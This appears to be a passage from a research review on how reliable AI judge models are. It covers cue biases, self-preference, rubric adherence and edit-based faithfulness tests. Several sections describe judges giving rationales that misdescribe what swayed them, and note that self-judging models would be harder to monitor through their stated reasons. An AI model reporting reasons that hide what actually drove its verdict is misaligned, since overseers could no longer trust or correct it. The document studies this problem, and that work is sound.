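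Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, distinguish perceiving a cue from using it. They gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, one of which also had citation-like features such as source titles and evidence blocks. Judges could call a tie, which was the correct verdict. On questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, GPT-5.5 preferred the answer with these features 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9%, and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%.

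In the verdicts that Zhao and colleagues audited, every rationale for choosing the cited answer used words related to sources or citations. But so did 96.5% of GPT-5.5's rationales for ties, even though the cited answer had not won. For HotpotQA ties, the figure was 40.1% for Claude and 15.6% for DeepSeek. A source-related word is therefore some evidence that the citations swayed DeepSeek, but almost no evidence that they swayed GPT-5.5. Zhao and colleagues treat these keyword counts only as supporting evidence, and their judges also name the winner before giving a reason.

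Comparing what judges mention with what changes their verdicts is more informative. Zhao and colleagues tested the parts of the citation display separately. Adding source labels alone made GPT-5.5 prefer the altered answer in 58.8% of comparisons. Adding evidence text without source labels never made it prefer the altered answer, and it usually preferred the plain one. When judges chose the cited answer, they often called it better supported or more verifiable, although the citations added no new facts. They identified roughly the right feature of the answer but described it as a real advantage.

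Judges mention citations readily and the author's age almost never, possibly because they mention a cue when it would pass as a good reason. Citations are a respectable reason to prefer an answer. A recent date is a plausible reason to prefer a scientific explanation but an odd reason to prefer a story, which would fit the sharp drop in mentions of dates from ELI5 to LitBench. The frequent mentions of ethnicity on ELI5 don't fit this explanation unless the judges were saying that it didn't affect their choice. A simpler explanation for the citations is that they are part of the answer, while the date labels are separate notes after it.

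If this idea is right, a self-judging model would be harder to monitor through its rationales. It would mention mostly the influences that looked legitimate, so a reader would learn least about those that most needed correcting.

### Labels on summaries of equal quality

Tapwal and colleagues, whose formal condition for faithful explanations failed to separate reasons that drive a verdict from rationalizations, also ran the widest range of cue experiments. Their judges were five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than the models that now train on their own judgments. Each judge compared two summaries of the same document and could call a tie.

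To keep real differences in quality out of the comparison, most of the experiments used two paraphrases by the same language model. When two people checked a sample of 100 comparisons, they called 94 and 92 of them ties. The labels presented one summary as the work of a language model ("LLM") and the other as the work of an older extractive system ("TradML"), which selects sentences from the document. There were five conditions:

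- blind, with no labels;
- true, with the nominally correct labels (on the paraphrase pairs, a language model in fact wrote both summaries);
- flipped, with the labels exchanged;
- placebo, with badges that look credible but carry no information;
- reveal-after, with flipped labels first and the nominally correct ones once the judge has given a verdict.

When the judges gave a direct verdict followed by a short explanation, they never called a tie in any condition where Tapwal and colleagues report counts. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 comparisons each judge preferred summary 1, which the true labels attribute to the language model.

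| Judge | Blind | True labels | Flipped labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The first two columns look like extreme deference to the label "LLM". Tapwal and colleagues measure the share of the change from the blind condition that follows the label. This share is 1.00 for every judge under true labels and about zero under flipped labels. They describe the latter result as minimal movement towards the incorrect label.

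All five judges still preferred summary 1, and Mistral and Zephyr preferred it every time, although a judge that followed the label would have switched to the other summary. These counts suggest that adding labels, whatever their content, pushed most judges towards summary 1, and most of the placebo results are consistent with this. The cause might be a preference for the first position or for the first verdict option in the prompt, though Tapwal and colleagues say they randomized the order of the summaries, which should have cancelled a simple position effect.

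The paper is also inconsistent about which summary the flipped labels favor. It is summary 2 in the methods section but summary 1 in the caption of an appendix table. On either reading, the reported shift in preference goes against the flipped labels. So the experiment shows that irrelevant additions to a prompt can strongly change verdicts, but it doesn't show that these judges preferred summaries because a label credited them to a language model.

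In a further check, the two summaries were identical and only the labels differed. The judges called a tie in 976 to 987 of 1,000 comparisons, so the labels alone rarely created a preference, at least under whichever of the three judging protocols produced those figures.

### Fixing the evidence before the verdict

Tapwal and colleagues compared direct verdicts with two other protocols. In one, they told the judge to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the other, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge wrote notes on each criterion and quoted passages to support them. It then scored each summary from 0 to 5 using only those notes, which it could not change, and the totals determined the verdict.

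In the reveal-after condition, judges revised 75–85% of their verdicts under the direct and criteria-based protocols once they saw the corrected labels, but only 5–22% under Proof-Before-Preference. Tapwal and colleagues interpret the lower rate as strong resistance to labels.

The high revision rates are hard to reconcile with the counts in the table. Mistral preferred summary 1 in every comparison under both flipped and true labels. If it only followed the labels it saw, correcting them should have changed nothing, yet it revised 76% of its direct verdicts. Perhaps being asked again led it to change its verdicts. Asking for a second verdict without changing the labels would test this, but the experiment didn't include that condition.

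The rates with Proof-Before-Preference are also low partly because the judges had few preferences to revise. Under this protocol they called a tie in 82–94% of blind comparisons and about as often with labels. A tie is the right verdict for two equivalent paraphrases, but it is unclear whether the protocol would also produce ties when one summary is better. In separate tests the judges almost always preferred language-model summaries to extractive ones, though Tapwal and colleagues don't say which protocol those tests used.

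Experiments by Zhao and colleagues give some reason for concern. They built pairs of answers that both reached the correct conclusion, but one left out a supporting step. Human annotators nearly always preferred the complete answer. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it every time. When instructed to put correctness first and disregard citation style and polish, Claude chose the complete answer only 71.5% of the time and called the rest ties, even though the instructions allowed it to count completeness of support. GPT-5.5 barely changed, choosing the complete answer 99% of the time under the same instructions.

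Zhao and colleagues also tried separating evidence from presentation. In one call, the judge turned both answers into plain records of their claims, reasoning and missing support. In another, it compared the records without access to the original answers. This restored the complete answer's win rate to between 97% and 100% for the three commercial judges. The result shows that a judge can ignore a cue and still detect moderate differences. It is weaker evidence about what drives the final comparison, because the records list missing support, and the first call may already have determined which answer would win.

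That design has an advantage over the printed prompt for Proof-Before-Preference, which leaves the summaries and their labels in view. Although the prompt tells the judge to use only its notes, a label could still affect the verdict directly.

The printed prompts also weaken the other comparison. Tapwal and colleagues describe the criteria-based protocol as reasoning before deciding, but its prompt puts the verdict field before the explanation. If the judges followed that order, they gave their verdicts before writing any reasoning. The protocol's poor results under some conditions therefore can't show that reasoning makes a judge more susceptible to cues.

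### Longer and more confident summaries

Tapwal and colleagues also ran two tests that changed the summaries themselves. In one, they padded a summary with redundant text. In the other, they rewrote it in a more assertive tone without changing its facts. These tests are closer to self-judging than the label experiments, because a model's own answers differ in length and confidence but don't come with labels saying who wrote them.

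Padding moved 4–11% of verdicts towards the longer summary under direct judging, 9–14% with the criteria-based prompt, and at most 2% with Proof-Before-Preference. The assertive tone had effects of nearly the same size. Tapwal and colleagues also report the share of changed verdicts that moved towards the cue, which reached 0.97 for padding with the criteria-based prompt. This share can make an effect sound larger than it is, since a judge that changed only 10% of its verdicts, nearly all in one direction, would score close to 1.

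The explanations followed the cues too. Between 30% and 55% of explanations after direct verdicts matched the padding cue, and between 48% and 67% matched the confidence cue. Tapwal and colleagues were looking for judges that reward length and justify it as "detail", or reward certainty and justify it as "precision". Such an explanation refers to the feature that moved the verdict but misdescribes it. Padding, for example, adds no detail.

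A self-rewarding model could do the same, which is one possible reason the answers in Yuan and colleagues' experiment grew longer. Scanning its rationales for the word "long" would miss this. Having the model judge each answer against a padded version would be a better test.

Tapwal and colleagues used text embeddings, which represent passages as vectors, to measure how much explanations changed when the verdict stayed the same. For label cues, they report changes of about 0.75 to 0.81, where 0 means identical. By their formula, the two explanations would need an average cosine similarity of about −0.5 to −0.6, which would be surprising for two comments on the same summaries. These figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set threshold, a measure the paper also defines. Either way, a change in wording doesn't show that an explanation became less accurate.

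The paper gives no confidence intervals and doesn't repeat the experiments with different random seeds. This hardly matters for the largest effects, since sampling error can't explain a change from 550 to 1,000. But with about 1,000 comparisons in each condition, chance could produce differences of up to roughly four points, the size of the smallest padding effects. It is also unclear whether judges with hundreds of billions of parameters would behave similarly, though the large citation effects in GPT-5.5 suggest that capability alone doesn't remove the problem.

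### A model's familiarity with its own text

A self-judging model is exposed to an influence that no label announces: it wrote the text it is judging. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery and colleagues found that models which were better at recognizing their own summaries also favored them more. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) offered a different explanation, which is that judges favor familiar text whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For an answer of $N$ tokens it is

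$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

If a model gives every token in an answer a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity because it generated them from tokens to which it assigned high probability.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even among texts in the lowest quarter of perplexity for each judge. The ratio was 1.48 on a coding benchmark and 1.03 on a health benchmark, where 1 would mean no self-preference. So perplexity doesn't explain all of the bias, at least for code. Self-preference was also stronger for outputs that the judge identified as its own in a separate prompt, with a ratio of 1.88 on the coding benchmark.

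Other researchers doubt there is much self-preference to explain. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed an experiment in which five models chose between human and machine descriptions of products, papers and films, with each model judging text from all five. The models strongly favored machine-written text, but a model's preference for its own text was only 1.9 percentage points larger than expected, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The experiment would very probably have detected a self-preference of five points, but not one of two or three.

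Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style by having ten recent models each select 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. All ten then scored the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Seven gave higher average scores to their own selections. The average advantage was 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluding two judges that barely distinguished between selections. This is good evidence against a general preference for one's own choices, but it can't rule out a preference for one's own prose, because the models didn't judge any prose.

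Judges in the same study scored a selection about 0.4 points higher when the prompt labeled it "your own selection" than when it was credited to "another language model", and it made almost no difference which label was true. All ten judges shifted in this direction. A model may therefore score work more generously simply because it is told the work is its own.

A general preference for one's own text matters less in the self-rewarding loop, though, because the model wrote all of the competing answers. Adding half a point to each would leave the ranking unchanged, apart from any effect of the five-point ceiling. But a bonus that depends on familiarity can change the ranking. Suppose answer A deserves 4.0 and answer B deserves 3.8, but the judge adds 0.1 to A and 0.5 to B because B is more typical of its own writing. B then ranks first, 4.3 to 4.1. Repeated over many pairs, this would train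 the model to write more predictable answers, even if it had no special preference for its own text over other models' text.

With no author label to mention, a judge could report this influence only by writing something like "this resembles what I would have written". Judges seem unlikely to mention familiarity unprompted, since in the experiments by Marioriyad and colleagues no more than about 2% of rationales mentioned the source even when the prompt stated it. However, those judges were explaining verdicts they had already given.

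Familiarity might instead appear in the rationale as praise for clear or natural writing. Such praise could be partly accurate, because predictable text is often easy to read. Żatuchin cites an experiment by a different Chen et al. in which rewriting both answers in a single style reduced self-preference by a third to a half, so style seems to account for some of the effect. A researcher could test whether the praise identifies the cause correctly by producing two versions of an answer that human readers find equally clear but that differ in perplexity for the judge. If the judge scored the more predictable version higher and credited its clarity, the rationale would be wrong about the cause.

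## Whether scores follow the reasons when the reasons are checked, edited or removed

A judge's reasons are easiest to compare with its verdict when the judge also expresses them as numbers. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges compare pairs of answers from Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. For each pair, the judge rated one answer against the other on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and briefly justified each rating. It then considered how much each criterion should count and gave an overall verdict. Because the verdict came last in a single response, the ratings could have influenced it.

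### How much of the verdict the ratings explain

Schematic adherence is the share of the variance in a judge's overall verdicts that its own criterion ratings explain. Let $o_i$ be the overall verdict in comparison $i$, converted to a number from 1 to 5, and let $f_{ij}$ be the rating on criterion $j$. A linear regression finds the weights $\beta_j$ that best predict the verdicts,

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i,$$

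and its fit is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2},$$

where $\hat{o}_i$ is the predicted verdict and $\bar{o}$ the average verdict. If the verdicts have a variance of 1.0 and the mean squared error of the predictions is 0.26, then $R^2$ is 0.74. A second regression adds squares and products of the ratings, so that style, for example, can count for more when the answer is correct. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two $R^2$ values.

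| Judge | Reasoning mode | Schematic adherence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | none | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | none | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B | on | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B | off | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | on | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | off | 0.10–0.13 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't apply the rubric they are given. But the low values could also arise because the prompt tells the judge to weigh the criteria according to the subject, while the regression fits one set of weights to every request. If a judge decided coding questions on correctness and poems on style, it would follow its ratings every time, but the regression would still fit poorly.

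This explanation probably can't account for DeepSeek's results, because the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93. If the ratings are nearly interchangeable, it hardly matters how the judge weighs them. The software also records "no preference" whenever it fails to extract a judgment from the response, and frequent failures would lower $R^2$ even if the judge had followed its ratings.

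High adherence is weak evidence that the ratings determine the verdict. A judge could form an overall preference first and then rate every criterion to match, which would produce a high $R^2$ and high correlations between the criteria. Low adherence is more informative if the extraction works, because it shows that the verdict didn't follow from the ratings.

A follow-up paper, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), converts the unexplained share into a measure of bias, $\sqrt{1-R^2}$. This measure is 0.51 for an adherence of 0.74 and 0.95 for an adherence of 0.10. The paper's method compresses the scores and adds random noise, so that a measured bias is unlikely to move the results by more than a chosen amount. This limits the damage from poor adherence but doesn't make the verdicts depend on the criteria.

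The mismatch almost vanishes when the benchmark combines many verdicts into a ranking of models, where the ratings explain 99.8% of the variance. But a self-judging model trains on preferences between individual answers, so the figures for individual verdicts are more relevant to it.

### Recovering the verdict from the rationale

Most rationales are free text without ratings. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a rationale at least shows which answer the judge chose. Twelve judges compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. In two of the setups, the judges wrote a rationale before each verdict. A separate model, trained to recognise whether one text implies another, then inferred the verdict from the rationale alone.

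This automatic method recovered between 60.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 86.9% (Gemini-2.5-Pro) of the judges' verdicts, with each possible verdict weighted equally. It recovered 82.7% of people's preferences from the rationales those people wrote, so some of the failures come from the method rather than the judges.

Mikhailov and colleagues also asked people to read 390 of the judges' rationales without seeing the request or the answers. When the judge had disagreed with the human annotator, these readers could infer the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales and the annotator's from 2%. They couldn't tell in most of the remaining cases. Judges' mistakes therefore rarely come from arguing for one answer and then choosing another.

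This agreement comes from the body of the rationale as well as from any closing sentence that names the winner. After the researchers masked explicit statements of preference, the automatic method still inferred the judge's verdict from 59.0% of the rationales for wrong verdicts, and the annotator's verdict from 22.5%.

Rationales for wrong verdicts also covered less of what was in the human annotators' rationales (21–23%, compared with 36–39% for correct verdicts). Poor reasons could have led to the wrong verdicts, but misreading an answer could also have caused both.

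The 87% figure has the same limitation, since a judge whose verdict was fixed before it wrote anything would produce rationales that were just as easy to read. Comparing the rationale with the verdict can't show whether the verdict was fixed first, but researchers can look for evidence of that in the model's internal activations.

### Reversing the meaning of the numbers

Even a judge with a settled opinion of an answer has to turn it into a number. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested whether judges follow the stated meaning of the scale when they do this. They reversed the scale, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and left the criteria unchanged. They then converted each reversed score $s^r$ back to the usual scale:

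$$\tilde{s}^r = s_{\min} + s_{\max} - s^r.$$

On a reversed five-point scale, a score of 1 converts to 5. A judge that follows the meaning of the scale should write different numbers, but its converted scores should stay the same.

Judges sometimes change their scores even when the prompt stays the same, so Kim and colleagues ran the usual scale twice. They subtracted the agreement between the usual and converted scores from the agreement between the two ordinary runs. On SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its score 97.7% of the time, but its converted score from the reversed scale matched only 80.8% of the time, a loss of 16.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4 repeated its score only 86.2% of the time and matched it after reversal 81.9% of the time, a loss of about four points.

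The loss was positive in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. It exceeded two points in 30 of them, and in 25 of those the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. All seven judges were sensitive to the direction of the scale on at least some benchmarks.

A judge might call a summary excellent and then, out of habit, give it a 5 on a scale where 5 means poor. The same judge would seem consistent on the usual scale. These results fit that explanation, but they compare only scores, so the judge's assessment of the summary could also have changed. They also count a shift from 5 to 4 as a disagreement, just like a shift from 5 to 1.

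Sensitivity to the scale affects training only if it changes which answers rank higher. On another benchmark, BiGGen-Bench, Gemma lost 12.3 points of agreement but ranked the AI systems identically in both directions. GPT-4o-mini lost 24.2 points, and the correlation between its two rankings (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.286, where 1 means identical. These rankings average over many answers, which gives errors much more chance to cancel than when a self-judging model ranks four answers to a single request.

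### Editing a checklist when the correct grade is known

To show that reasons drive scores, an experimenter has to change the reasons. Somov and colleagues place their experiment among studies that edit or cut short a model's reasoning to test whether its answer depends on it, such as *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham and colleagues, 2023). A more recent example is *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), which makes counterfactual changes to the reasoning of models trained to think at length. These tests are hard to interpret when the reasoning is free text, because much of it may be redundant or stylistic. If the answer stays the same after an edit, the edited sentence may just have been unimportant.

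Somov and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate text into a decision, so every edit implies one correct new decision. The task closest to judging uses RiceChem, a set of 1,233 answers by chemistry students. For each answer, a model marks six to eight checklist items True or False, and the grade is the number marked True.

In one example, a student explains why removing each further electron from silicon takes more energy. Qwen-3 8B marked seven of eight checklist items True and gave the answer a 7. The experimenters then changed one item from True to False, the one on whether the student correctly explains how potential energy relates to ionization energy. They started the model's response with the edited checklist, stopped just before the grade, and had the model continue. With the question and the student's answer unchanged, the model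 gave a 6, as the edited checklist required.

Two measures summarize the results. Let $m_i$ be the model's own checklist for answer $i$, $y_i$ its grade and $C(m_i)$ the grade that the checklist implies. An asterisk marks the edited checklist and the grade that follows it. Then

$$F_{\text{ID}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[C(m_i) = y_i]$$

is the share of grades that match the model's own checklist, and

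$$F_{\text{Strong}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[C(m_i) = y_i \text{ and } C(m_i^*) = y_i^*]$$

is the share of cases in which the grade matches the checklist both before and after the edit. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The silicon example passes both tests.

A second published example shows why the two measures need careful interpretation. The paper describes a model's checklist for a weaker answer as supporting its grade of 6, but the printed checklist has only four items marked True. When the experimenters replaced it with the correct checklist, which has two items marked True, the model gave a 2. The new grade matched the new checklist exactly, but going by the printed marks, the case fails $F_{\text{Strong}}$ because the original grade didn't match the original checklist.

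The largest of the twelve models, Qwen3-235B, had an $F_{\text{ID}}$ of 0.83 and an $F_{\text{Strong}}$ of 0.70. Somov and colleagues take such a gap to mean that the model seems consistent but ignores edits. However, $F_{\text{Strong}}$ requires the model to succeed twice, so ordinary counting errors lower it even if the model treats both checklists alike.

A third measure in the paper, $F_{\text{OOD}}$, measures only whether the grade matches the edited checklist. For Qwen3-235B it is 0.83, the same as $F_{\text{ID}}$. If the model graded each checklist correctly 83% of the time, with independent errors, it would get both right in $0.83 \times 0.83 \approx 0.69$ of cases, close to the observed 0.70. So on this task, the largest model shows no sign of following edited checklists less often than its own.

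The same correction makes the problem smaller for the twelve models as a group. Their average gap between $F_{\text{ID}}$ and $F_{\text{Strong}}$ is 0.18, but the average match between grade and checklist falls only from 0.63 before the edit to 0.58 after it. The match falls much more for some small models, such as Gemma-2 2B, where it drops from 0.58 to 0.36. For Llama-3.1 70B, it rises from 0.70 to 0.77.

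The other tasks gave very different results. In AVeriTeC, the model answers yes-or-no questions about a claim and then decides whether the evidence supports it. In TabFact, it writes a query that checks a statement against a table. In CRUXEval, it traces a short program line by line and then gives the output. The table shows the results for Qwen3-235B.

| Task | Matches its own text ($F_{\text{ID}}$) | Matches the edited text ($F_{\text{OOD}}$) | Matches both ($F_{\text{Strong}}$) |
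|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (grading) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| AVeriTeC (fact-checking) | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| TabFact (tables) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| CRUXEval (code) | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The drop on CRUXEval is far too large for independent errors to explain, because the program remains in the prompt and a capable model can work out the program's output without relying on the trace. The fact-checking result is harder to interpret because, with only two possible verdicts, an $F_{\text{ID}}$ of 0.45 is so low that something else, such as badly formatted responses, probably contributed.

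Somov and colleagues suggest that models rely less on the intermediate text when they can solve the task directly. Without a checklist, the models averaged 82% accuracy on fact-checking and 27% on grading. A judge of open-ended answers can usually form an overall impression without listing points, so self-judging may be closer to fact-checking. But none of the four tasks tests this, and all have a fixed rule that an ordinary rationale lacks.

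Qwen 3's built-in reasoning mode was off in these experiments. With it on, an unedited reasoning trace might have preserved more of the original decisions.

### Letting a tool calculate the score

If a model gives the wrong grade after an edit, it may have miscounted, or it may have graded the student's answer directly. To reduce miscounting, Somov and colleagues gave the model a tool that calculates the grade from the checklist, so the model only had to copy the True and False values into a list. Across eight models and four tasks, the gap between $F_{\text{ID}}$ and $F_{\text{Strong}}$ usually fell below 0.03.

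Some small models kept larger gaps on the grading task (0.26 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.18 for Falcon-3 3B), apparently because they struggled to write the tool call correctly. The size of the improvement on fact-checking is uncertain because the paper's text gives original gaps as high as 0.63, while the largest in its main table is 0.41.

Somov and colleagues conclude that the original gaps came largely from errors in computation. That is plausible for grading, where the largest models followed edited checklists about as often as their own. But the tool takes over the choice of grade as well as the arithmetic, so the model can bypass the checklist only by copying it incorrectly. The gap would therefore close whether the model had been miscounting or grading the answer directly.

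The tool also closed the gap on the code task, but there Somov and colleagues conclude that it had blocked a shortcut. The same result is therefore used to support miscounting on one task and bypass on another. Their conclusion about code is reasonable mainly because the larger Qwen models, which were generally better at the task, followed the edited traces less often than some much smaller models did.

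A better test of miscounting would remove the student's answer and leave only the checklist, so any remaining errors could not come from grading the answer directly. Checking which wrong grades the model gives would also help. A model that ignored the edit would tend to repeat its original grade, while miscounting should produce a wider range of errors.

Self-judging systems could adopt the tool, since the self-rewarding prompt already divides the score into five points. The judge could mark each point as earned or not, and a program could add them up. The score would then always follow the marks. But the judge could still decide that an answer deserves a 4 before considering the individual points, then choose marks that add up to 4.

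### Instructions and training to follow edits

A model might ignore an edited checklist because it contradicts the student's answer, which may be reasonable. If the checklist lists an explanation as missing but the student's answer in the prompt includes it, a careful grader has reason to trust the answer. Somov and colleagues therefore tried telling the models that someone might have altered the checklist and that it should take priority over the original text. A stronger version of the instruction called the checklist "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH".

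The instructions had inconsistent effects. The strongest version raised Qwen-3 8B's $F_{\text{Strong}}$ from 0.52 to 0.63 on grading but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.21 on fact-checking. It had the opposite effect on Llama-3.1 8B, whose score fell from 0.27 to 0.17 on grading and rose from 0.26 to 0.35 on fact-checking. So uncertainty about which text to trust doesn't seem to be the only cause of the original failures.

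The researchers then trained both models with direct preference optimization. In each training pair, the preferred response followed the edited text, and the rejected response kept the original decision. Qwen's $F_{\text{Strong}}$ on grading rose from 0.52 to 0.73. On the code task, it rose from 0.30 to 0.37, and Llama's rose from 0.22 to 0.34.

For Qwen on the grading task, however, most of the gain came from better consistency with its own checklists, since $F_{\text{ID}}$ rose from 0.63 to 0.86. Among cases where the model had matched its own checklist, the share that also matched the edited one barely changed, from about 83% (0.52/0.63) to 85% (0.73/0.86). The code task gives better evidence that training made the models more responsive to edits, since this share rose from 55% to 62% for Qwen and from 69% to 83% for Llama.

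In fact-checking, training raised Qwen's accuracy from 0.63 to 0.92 and its agreement score, $F_{\text{ID}}$, from 0.72 to 0.93. But its verdicts followed edited reasons no more often than before ($F_{\text{Strong}}$ went from 0.31 to 0.29). A developer who monitored only accuracy and agreement would see a great improvement in the judge without seeing that its response to edited reasons had not improved.

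### Judging without a rationale

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, used GPT-4.1 to compare two models' answers to 500 difficult coding and mathematics requests. The judge reasoned before giving its verdict in one setup and gave only the verdict in another. GPT-4.1 judged each pair in both orders, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts into a win for either model or a tie.

The outcomes with and without reasoning differed on 41.6% of requests. But the outcome also changed when Yorke reran the same setup, on 21.2% of requests with reasoning and 5.6% without. Subtracting the average of the two rerun rates leaves 28.2 percentage points.

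Most of the changes involved ties. Without reasoning, 31.4% of outcomes became ties, 6.2% stopped being ties and 4.0% switched from one winner to the other. A tie can arise when the judge prefers whichever answer is shown first, because its verdicts for the two orders then cancel out. Some of the extra ties may therefore reflect a stronger position bias rather than a judgment that the answers were equally good.

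The setup without reasoning also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, so Yorke doesn't attribute the whole difference to the reasoning text. Two other setups, which put accuracy first, help a little to isolate the reference answer's effect, because neither asks for one. There, the average score fell by about 3.5 points without reasoning, compared with 4.1 in the main comparison, so the reference answer probably doesn't explain most of the shift in the average.

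The reruns provide more direct evidence that the text affects the verdict. Yorke set the temperature to zero, but small numerical differences can still change a hosted model's output. If such a difference changes an early word, the rest of the rationale may change too. Verdicts varied much more when the model reasoned first than when it didn't, even though the requests and answers were the same. This is most likely because different rationales led to different verdicts, although much of the effect may have come from sentences that stated a conclusion.

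At temperature zero, a judge that assigns 51% to one verdict and 49% to another will nearly always give the first, so the low rate without reasoning doesn't mean that the judge was more certain.

These results may seem to conflict with the finding by Wang and colleagues that writing an explanation narrows the distribution of a judge's scores. They are compatible, because the total variance of the score $S$ for a fixed input $x$ has two parts:

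$$\text{Var}(S \mid x) = E[\text{Var}(S \mid x, R)] + \text{Var}(E[S \mid x, R]).$$

The first part is the uncertainty that remains after the judge has written a rationale $R$. The second is the variation between rationales, which would be zero if the rationale had no effect on the score.

Suppose a judge that gives no rationale scores an answer 2 half of the time and 4 the other half, for a variance of 1. Suppose that when it reasons first, half of its rationales always lead to a 2 and the other half always lead to a 4. The variance is still 1, but all of it now lies between rationales, and the probabilities after any single rationale would show complete certainty. Wang and colleagues measured something close to the variance within a single rationale, while Yorke's reruns suggest that the variance between rationales can be substantial.

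Rationales seem to matter most in close cases. When the judge used reasoning and a separate run had produced an exact tie, 43.4% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% when the judge had shown one of its two strongest levels of preference. This matters for self-judging because several answers from one model are often similar in quality. However, a loop that trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers avoids many of the closest comparisons.

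Asking for a rationale does not reliably make a judge more accurate. Mikhailov and colleagues measured agreement with human annotators using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to ties and to preferences for either answer. Rationales raised the average score by 1.4 points when judges assessed all five criteria at once and lowered it by 1.5 points when they assessed each criterion separately. The gain came largely from three weak judges, which produced more usable verdicts when they wrote rationales, while six of the other nine got worse. These averages can't show how many verdicts changed, because improvements and new mistakes cancel out.

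Feng and colleagues report that increasing a model's depth of reasoning improved consistency only slightly. The self-written rubrics helped more, and also reduced by 11.0% the number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking. What the judge writes before its verdicts can therefore matter more than how long it reasons. But the rubric came before every comparison, so this result is little evidence of whether the reasons given for a particular pair determined the choice.

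### Corrupting and correcting reasons

The effect of an edit also depends on whether it adds or corrects an error. Somov and colleagues introduced an error into a model's checklist or other intermediate text when it was correct, and replaced the text with the correct version when it was wrong. On most tasks, most models followed the edits that added errors more often than the corrections, and the difference was clearest for grading and tables.

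This is surprising because the original input supports a correction, so even a model that ignored the corrected checklist would reach the right grade if it graded the student's answer well. Somov and colleagues conclude that edits disturb a good answer more easily than they fix a bad one.

However, the comparison involves different cases, because corrections apply only where the model made a mistake, and those student answers are probably harder to grade. Corrections can also change more of the text. In the two published grading examples, the corrupting edit changed one item and the correction changed two. An experimenter could separate the effect of the edit's direction from the difficulty of the answer by corrupting a correct checklist and then restoring it for the same answer.

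The two edits serve different purposes, and a judge could pass one test and fail the other. Corrupting a rationale is the stricter test of whether it drives the score, because the rationale and the answer then support different scores. Correcting a rationale is more relevant to human oversight, because a person who fixes a mistake in a judge's reasons will want the score to change.

An experimenter could also make a milder edit that suits self-judging models, by swapping the three rationales that the self-rewarding loop produces for each answer. They would remove any statement of the score from the rationales, then have the judge score the answer again. The judge would have written every rationale about that same answer, which avoids the artificial conflict of a corrupted checklist. But if all three rationales made the same criticism, swapping them couldn't show whether that criticism affected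 the score.

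## Whether the verdict is settled inside the model before the reasons are written

Even when a judge model writes its reasons before its score, the score may already be determined before it writes the first word. Researchers have looked for signs of this in the model's internal computation.

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at every token position. The activations at the last position before the rationale matter most here, because by then the model has processed the answer but hasn't written any reasons.

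A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from activations. A common kind computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are values that researchers fit on examples, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability. To test whether a judge's score is predictable in advance, they would fit the probe to the scores that the judge goes on to give.

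An accurate probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might detect an answer's length in the activations of a judge whose scores ignore length. If longer answers tended to be better, the probe's output would still predict the scores.

An activation intervention changes some of a model's activations during a run and lets the run continue. Steering adds a chosen direction $v$ with strength $\alpha$ to an activation $h$, giving $h' = h + \alpha v$. Patching copies in activations from another run, and ablation removes a component. If the verdict changes, the altered activations can influence it. But the model may not rely on them in ordinary use, because the intervention can push the network into a state it would never reach by itself.

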